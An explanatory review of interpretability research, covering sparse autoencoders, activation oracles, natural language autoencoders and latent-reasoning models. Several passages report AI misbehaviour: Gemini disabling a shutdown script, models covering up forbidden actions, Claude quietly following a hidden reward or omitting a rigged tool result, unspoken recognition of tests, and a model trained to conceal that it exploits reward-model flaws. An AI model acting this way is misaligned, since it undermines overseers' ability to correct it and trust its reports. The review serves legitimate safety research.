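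A feature's absence is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme before the model had started the line in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied. When they planted a different rhyme word at that point, the line ended in that word in 70% of cases. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme in advance, or it may have planned it in a way that the 30 million features don't cover.

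Tests on the original model also need careful interpretation. The researchers apply a change up to a chosen layer and hold activations before that layer at their altered values. Direct effects within that range automatically match the graph, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Predicted effects after that layer may not appear, either because the graph has missed a competing mechanism or because a chain of several steps exists only in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on whether the model's output changes as predicted.

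### Would other researchers find the same parts?

If features are the real units of a network, different researchers should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% were shared.

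One reply is that each run finds only some of a larger set of real directions, much as two pocket dictionaries of the same language contain different words. A feature that appears in only one run's list can still pass a causal test. If this is right, no single list is complete, so a researcher who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

Some of the variation may arise because many concepts don't fit a single direction. Michael Byun of the interpretability company Goodfire told TechTalks' *Inside BSF* that autoencoder features "shatter" concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperatures, years and colours. A vision model may represent the angle of a curve as one connected range, but the autoencoder gives 10 degrees and 20 degrees separate features. The boundaries between features would then depend on the autoencoder as much as on the model.

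The labels people give these parts can also be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons and directions in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The top sentences from one collection of texts often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron often had a different theme in another collection. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have been confident in a label that didn't describe what the neuron encoded. Astral Codex Ten reports that later features had the same weakness. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any text that was vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and to some text with no logical connection to God.

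People can also miss a theme that is there. The 6-and-9 feature responded to astronomical tables, company accounts and journal citations, which look unrelated until one works out the sums. Studying the examples more closely won't settle whether someone has imagined a theme or missed one, but testing a prediction that could fail helps. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. That gives labellers a reason to look at what a feature affects as well as what activates it.

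Even with correct labels, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. For example, a network might answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is on. It could do this by checking for "*A* or *B*" and excluding "both", or by checking for "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*" and accepting either. Both explanations predict the right answer for all four possible inputs, and they differ only in what they predict will happen when someone disables a part.

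Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained networks on logical tasks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, many interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. That seems reasonable for engineering, but people still wouldn't know which of the algorithms the network follows. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, because a large network allows far more rival explanations but also provides far more behaviour to test them against.

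### Back to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. His essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, reinterprets the best-known example of a muddled neuron, one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks this neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases make "V shape" a more convincing label than "cats and cars".

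He explains most other muddled neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up others derived from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of computer code and to some Bengali. He decoded the strings and found that they were words with "pr".

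His preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, he had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons.

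If the figures hold up, they weaken the objection that the parts depend on an autoencoder's training run, because neurons belong to the model itself. An MLP processes each neuron's value separately, so its neurons can't be swapped for arbitrary mixtures of them, as the numbers in the residual stream can. However, Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and it is easier for a pole to have "one main job" and some offshoots than for a neuron to have a label that predicts its activity.

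IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still have more than one meaning. He also doubts that labelling most neurons would guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks, and labelling each neuron separately wouldn't reveal this. A technical paper with the full evidence has not yet appeared.

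### The dispute over full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that AI models are complex systems, like weather or living things, which people rarely understand by tracing every small mechanism. A model can take up a terabyte, and a faithful explanation of it may be too long for anyone to grasp. They recommended starting from larger patterns of activity across the network.

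Their argument is strongest against the possibility of a complete account of a model. It doesn't rule out short explanations of particular answers, such as the Dallas circuit. But researchers got satisfying insight on only a quarter of short prompts, so these successes don't show that such explanations will together explain the whole model.

By the end of 2025, one of the leading teams, at Google DeepMind, had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main aim (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, although they couldn't rule out that more time and money would achieve it. They now choose a concrete task, start with the simplest method that might work, and measure whether that method works.

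Part of their reason was a year of work on sparse autoencoders. They had mostly measured progress by how accurately a short list of features could copy an activation, but they couldn't tell how much a smaller copying error mattered. They learned more from practical tasks. They had expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly didn't. They concluded that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, but that a purpose-made set of examples works better once researchers know what they want to find. Anthropic was still developing new versions of the autoencoder in June 2026, which is consistent with that more limited role.

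Nanda and colleagues also describe how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of mathematics problems. They read its chain of thought, saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and told it that shutdown did. After that it always complied. They could use this simplest method, without analyzing activations, only because the model had written down what it was considering.

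The change drew criticism from both sides. In a comment on the post, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said that the field had followed its leading figures for too long. Another commenter objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by asking which problems they would solve within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but think that more already do it than the results justify.

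Anthropic's interpretability team, which had made the attribution graphs, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science at several levels of abstraction.

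Lindsey's reasons make it more important to look inside models, even as researchers become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, so investigators can rely less on finding the answer in the text, which is where Nanda's team found it with Gemini. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

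A partial map is enough to answer that kind of question if it includes the cause. Showing that a model has no hidden plan is harder, because the plan could be in a part the map leaves out. Chris Olah, who pioneered this research and works at Anthropic, has said that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* contrasts this remark with Cammarata's optimism.

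## Can another model translate internal states into sentences?

A sentence can express how concepts are related, unlike a list of words. Several research groups have therefore trained one language model to describe the activations of another. Anyone who reads English can use these descriptions without labelling features or drawing graphs. Checking whether the descriptions are true is harder, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare them with.

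### Questions with known answers

The earlier systems avoided this problem by using activations that researchers already knew something about. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, before a message and ran a model on the combined text. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. They then fed activations from the message into a copy of the model, called the decoder, and trained the decoder to answer the questions correctly. They say collecting such pairs of activations and descriptions is a key difficulty.

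Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens next to the question. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* to the oracle's own residual stream *h*, scaled to the same length:

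*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

They tested the oracles on models with secrets. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but had been trained never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, the secret was an instruction written in a simple code, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. The oracle's training data included no activations from models with secrets.

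Researchers can train oracles directly only on facts the researchers already know, and Barez and colleagues list generalisation beyond those facts among LatentQA's open challenges. Oracles can also guess from the question. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may answer yes because the question makes that sound likely. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often gave wrong answers without expressing uncertainty, because they had not been trained to express it.

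### A round trip through English

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a method that needs neither known answers nor questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

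If *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output, then training minimises

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructor reduces the error to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

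The reconstructor produces numbers, so the researchers can calculate how each of its weights affects the error and adjust the weights directly. The verbalizer produces words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so they train it with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If one description leaves an error of 0.2 and another 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

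This doesn't work with a fresh copy of the model, which has never received a mid-layer activation as input and responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would need to be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. They trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training added roughly the same amount.

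The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "purple" for every activation about Japan, and the reconstructor learned to turn "purple" back into Japan, the pair would score just as well. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the text in ordinary English, but neither ensures that it is accurate.

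The descriptions became more informative during training. In one set of tests, a second model answered questions about the original text or the first model's behaviour from the description alone, and its accuracy improved for all three Claude models studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classifying texts for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so the results don't show that the NLA reveals anything a careful reader would miss.

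### Four cases and how the researchers checked them

Better evidence comes from cases in which the team compared a description with something else. One began with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete as a rhyming couplet. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description mentioned "rabbit" several times. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two outputs, and added it to the model's residual stream at the line break:

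*h*_new = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. The model now ended the couplet with "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit". The change worked about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

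A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not specify which number to write, so the description had probably captured something the model used in choosing. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

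The descriptions were most useful to the engineers in investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely any other. The team began to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched for them and found some.

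In the last case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it influenced the reply more than a feature for the tool's 92. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

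In each of these cases, researchers got a hypothesis from the description and most of the evidence for it from a different method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised them as tests. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its internal states contained the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

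Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how common test awareness is by sampling 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counting the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, 16% of responses were test-aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never wrote down any suspicion, and 26% were test-aware on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The rate in ordinary conversations with users was below 1%.

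No one can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate changed when it should. When they added a direction representing "being tested" to the residual stream, the rate rose on all six evaluations, and it fell on all six when they subtracted the direction. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

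These checks show that the measure responds to the model's suspicion, but it can't be read as a probability, because sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would have given higher rates. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions revealed that suspicion. The sample usually skipped the sentence where the model wrote this, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test.

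### Finding a hidden motive

The team ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. Those researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to investigate. It succeeded only if it found that Haiku behaved in all these ways to exploit what it took to be known flaws in reward models.

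Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA. Without an NLA, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other habits. In successful runs, the agent got Haiku to show one of its habits and then found descriptions that linked the habit to flaws in reward models.

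The agent still failed more than 80% of the time, and the NLA didn't help it find significantly more of the individual habits. The NLA also gave no benefit when the agent could search the documents from Haiku's initial training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. Results also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just below the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those for a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only particular habits, so an investigator who had trained only the second NLA would have missed the connection.

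The method requires a lot of computation, which limits how widely it can be used. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Which statements to believe

Many statements in the descriptions are false. In the carrot example, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appear nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call such fluent but false statements confabulations. To see when they occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the text Opus had been reading. According to Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders*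 (2026), 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims giving a specific detail.

The mistakes are usually related to the text. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, a verbalizer may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. So even a description with mostly wrong details can help someone tell what the passage is about.

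The researchers also described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true, so they gave weight to the repeated mentions of Russian. Repetition isn't proof, because a verbalizer that produces the same claim regardless of the activations would also repeat it. That explanation was less likely in the language cases because other languages were nearly absent.

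Readers can test such rules only on claims about the input. They can check whether a passage mentions a king, but they have no text to check for a claim that the model suspects a trick. The published error rates don't show whether claims about the model's thinking are more or less accurate than claims about the input. The verbalizer's training gives some reason for caution. It first learned from Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, and it could go on making such guesses with little support from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt for these guesses "deliberately leads the witness", and that they used mostly ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant to limit the bias.

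### How a false description can score well

A description can identify the right activation without being true, just as "the doctor by the window" may help a party guest find the right man even if he is a baker. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a good reconstruction shows the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

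Zhang and Turner tested whether an NLA can achieve a high FVE when its claims are false. They trained one NLA on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and started another on summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the NLA that started from falsehoods reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. The ordinary NLA's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

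Zhang and Turner suggest that the false descriptions worked because they still contained some truth. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to get everything wrong, and that word is especially useful to the reconstructor. Another NLA, which started from only the part of each summary about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn.

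In a milder experiment, they had each summary end with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. So training removes useless statements, but a false statement can survive if it is useful or takes up too little space to matter.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The real description scored higher than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy with one claim changed to something false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The original descriptions probably contained false claims already, so the second test measures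 the effect of adding one more, which was very small.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of them. Dingeto regards this figure as a lower bound, because the test misses some information the activation is known to contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell true claims from false ones in a single description.

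More worryingly, the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code in which, for example, "purple" means Japan. The description would look like English, but only the reconstructor could decode it. If so, rewording the text should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite descriptions and also found almost no loss.

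However, private codes can form. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known, and codes appeared in all five runs of the standard method. The reconstruction depended on false wording that a second, separately trained reconstructor couldn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably push their own NLAs toward private codes too. So far, the evidence from the larger NLAs suggests ordinary inaccuracy, which a person can at least detect by checking the text against the input.

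### The input, the describer or the model?

Even a true description may reveal nothing new about the model. A verbalizer could reconstruct the input text from the activation and describe that text, which the reader already has, or it could answer from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether these methods convey facts that one can learn from a model's internal states but not by reading its input or questioning it.

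They first showed that some popular tests don't require access to activations. One asks a decoder to name, for example, a country's currency from the activations a model produced while reading about that country. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA decoder averaged 64%, and so did a plain copy of Llama that read the text instead of the activations. In another experiment, they trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as good as the decoder's in most categories.

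Li and colleagues then trained models on biographies of invented people. If a model has learned that an invented Maria likes mancala, a decoder that wasn't trained on her biography can get this only from the model's activations. When the facts about each person were random, the LatentQA decoder was right at most 8% of the time. When the foods, sports and countries were also invented, it was never right. The researchers also reversed the set-up, so that the decoder had learned the invented facts and the model under study hadn't. The decoder then gave the correct answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were lucky guesses among ten or fewer options, but a faithful translator would not have given an answer, because the model had not learned the facts.

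Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of this test and got a less discouraging result. They gave their oracles only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for the person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles were right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had not been trained on these facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations. Broader training therefore helps, though most answers were still wrong.

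The NLA cases partly answer the objection. An NLA's description is too short to reproduce a long input in full, although it sometimes quotes a sentence. The number 491 wasn't in the prompt. A verbalizer could have recovered the arithmetic problem and solved it independently, but the attribution graph showed the same answer inside the model under study. The experiment with rewards and penalties is stronger evidence, because changing the description changed what the model did.

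The hidden-motive test is harder to interpret. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had also been trained on the documents about the Oxford study and may have mentioned them because of that training rather than the activations. An auditor would still have learned something true about Haiku, which had the same training, but wouldn't know whether the idea was active at that moment. Both NLAs started from the same copy, yet only the one for the lower layer mentioned reward models, which suggests that the activations did affect the output.

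The objection is strongest when a person already has the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. A reader can learn from a description of one activation what is present at that point, but still has to guess what it leads to.

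### Retraining with a better reward

Slava Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to NLAs and published it in March 2026. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and examined four that Anthropic had released. They confirmed that the descriptions are informative, since another model given only the description could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. They also confirmed that the descriptions contain confabulations, as more than three-quarters of the claims had no support in the text.

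They also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner saw the same trend, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate for Claude. The later studies used much smaller models, which may explain the difference. All the figures come from AI judges that compare claims with the input, so a true statement about the model's own thinking would count as unsupported.

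Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best compromise between two opposite directions is no more accurate than its guess without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

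Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred version of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the blur. If the blurred arrow seems to point north-east, "north or south" settles that it points north. The table shows the share of claims that the input didn't support:

| Model under study | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
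|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions remained about as useful, scoring within four points of those from the retrained NLAs on the prediction tests. They also contained fewer contradictions and unfinished sentences. Despite these improvements, most claims in a Flow-NLA description probably still lack support.

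As a more direct remedy, Denamganaï proposes training NLAs on pairs of true and false descriptions and rewarding them for telling the two apart. This would again require known answers for at least some of the training.

Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, small added components must decode chosen facts from the model's activations, which forces the model to keep those facts in a decodable form. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then produced descriptions that were almost perfectly accurate about the chosen facts, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, the descriptions were correct about the chosen facts less than half the time. However, a separate probe could reliably distinguish the NLA's true claims from its false ones. Readers can use the probe to check a description independently, but only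 for facts that the developers chose before training.

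## What happens when these methods are tried on models built to reason in vectors?

Coconut and similar models replace written reasoning steps with vectors, so a reader who can't interpret the vectors has almost no other evidence of how the model reasoned. But these models are convenient to study because they are small and most of the problems they are given have known intermediate results, so researchers can check whether a tool has found the right results.

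### How the models learn to stop writing

Researchers have examined two designs most closely, Coconut and CODI. Both insert a fixed number of steps, usually six, between the question and the answer, during which the model writes no text. At each step, Coconut feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input. CODI does the same, but first passes the state through a small two-layer network trained with the rest of the model. After the last step, a special token switches the model back to writing text.

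Nobody knows what the right vectors would be, so developers can't give a model examples to copy. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains that both designs learn from written solutions instead. For example, a problem might ask how big a team of 3 becomes if it recruits 5 people and each member then recruits 2 more. The written solution has the steps 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Coconut first learns to write such steps. Its developers then replace the first step with a vector and train the model further, then do the same with the second step, and so on until no written steps remain.

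CODI learns to do both at once. The same network practises each problem in two modes, one with written steps and one with six vectors. If *a* is the hidden state just before the answer in the written mode, and *b* is the same state in the silent mode, training adds the penalty

|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

Only the silent mode has to change to reduce this penalty, so the vectors should bring the network to roughly the state it would have reached by writing. But the penalty doesn't specify what any one vector should contain.

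Huginn-3.5B, the looped model that Geiping and colleagues trained, runs its block of four layers repeatedly before each token. It has no silent positions, and it didn't learn by compressing written solutions.

### Finding 8 and 16

The team problem comes from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a short December 2025 project by Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues. They trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and applied the logit lens to its six vectors. The third vector decoded to 8 and the fifth to 16. The answer, 24, didn't appear in the vectors because the written solutions used for training left out the last step. Most of the other tokens had low probabilities and made little sense.

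The same two positions held the intermediate results across 1,000 problems, which the researchers made by putting different numbers into 20 templates. The intermediate results appeared clearly even when the model then gave a wrong answer.

To check whether the model used these numbers, the researchers replaced single vectors with averages of vectors from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when the other problems told different stories but had the same intermediate result, such as 8. When the intermediate result was different, accuracy fell noticeably, but only at the third and fifth positions.

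They also tried to produce a particular wrong answer. If the fifth vector in the team problem stood for 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. Across their problems, these swaps led to the predicted answer much more often than random vectors did, though still not very often. One reason may be that the question still pointed to the original answer.

The researchers also averaged the question's activations over 50 versions to obscure its numbers. The model was then almost never right. Restoring the original six vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact question. Vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. So the vectors seem to contribute mainly the two intermediate results, but the model also depends heavily on the question.

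A person who knows this can predict some of the model's mistakes, cause others on purpose and teach a colleague to do both. The explanation is less complete, because the lens shows 8 and 16 but not the multiplication that connects them.

### An answer that changes inside a loop

Evidence on Huginn is much thinner. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* describes a 30-hour project in which the ordinary logit lens produced nothing readable. Results improved when the researcher first passed the hidden state through the model's final layers. For 732 + 359, the third digit of the answer read as 0 after 22 loops and as 9 after 23, and the model then correctly answered 1091. With only 16 loops, it would have got that digit wrong.

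However, this adapted lens shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped looping at that point, so it reveals when the answer settles but not how the model adds the numbers. On a problem about cakes, the lens also returned the word "adding", which is closer to a description of a step. The researcher didn't alter any of these states, so it is unclear whether the model uses what the lens found.

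### Problems the models solve without their vectors

Interpreting a silent step makes little sense if the model doesn't need it. In April 2026, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B need their silent steps. They used school arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A typical puzzle might state that every wug is a blick, every blick is a dax and Tom is a wug, and then ask whether Tom is a dax or a fep.

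Researchers cut the models' reasoning in vectors short and made them answer early. In arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its vectors. On the puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote out their reasoning still needed between 47% and 98% of their steps.

This is a problem for the best-known claim about Coconut. Its creators suggested that a vector can hold several possible paths through a puzzle at once, which would let the model search them in parallel (a breadth-first search). Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version, built on GPT-2, did score 98% on ProsQA, compared with 74% for written reasoning and 76% for immediate answers. But Coconut's training included written solutions, unlike the immediate-answer model's.

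For a fairer comparison, they used a method from Cywinski and colleagues to train single models that could answer in all three ways. Coconut then did equally well on the puzzles with and without its vectors, and for CODI the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points, so the advantage had come from the training. The vectors help a little in arithmetic. Cywinski and colleagues' model solved 41.6% of problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, when it used its vectors, and 36.7% when it answered immediately.

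In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether the models follow the chain of statements in a puzzle. They edited 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other answer became correct, for example by changing "every blick is a dax" to "every blick is a fep". Among puzzles it had originally answered correctly, a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning switched to the new answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI.

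As Coconut's developers replaced more written steps with vectors during training, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of edited puzzles on which it switched answers fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. It had probably learned a shortcut that works on the original puzzles. Someone who assumed that the model follows the links would predict its answers to those puzzles well but be wrong about most of the edited ones.

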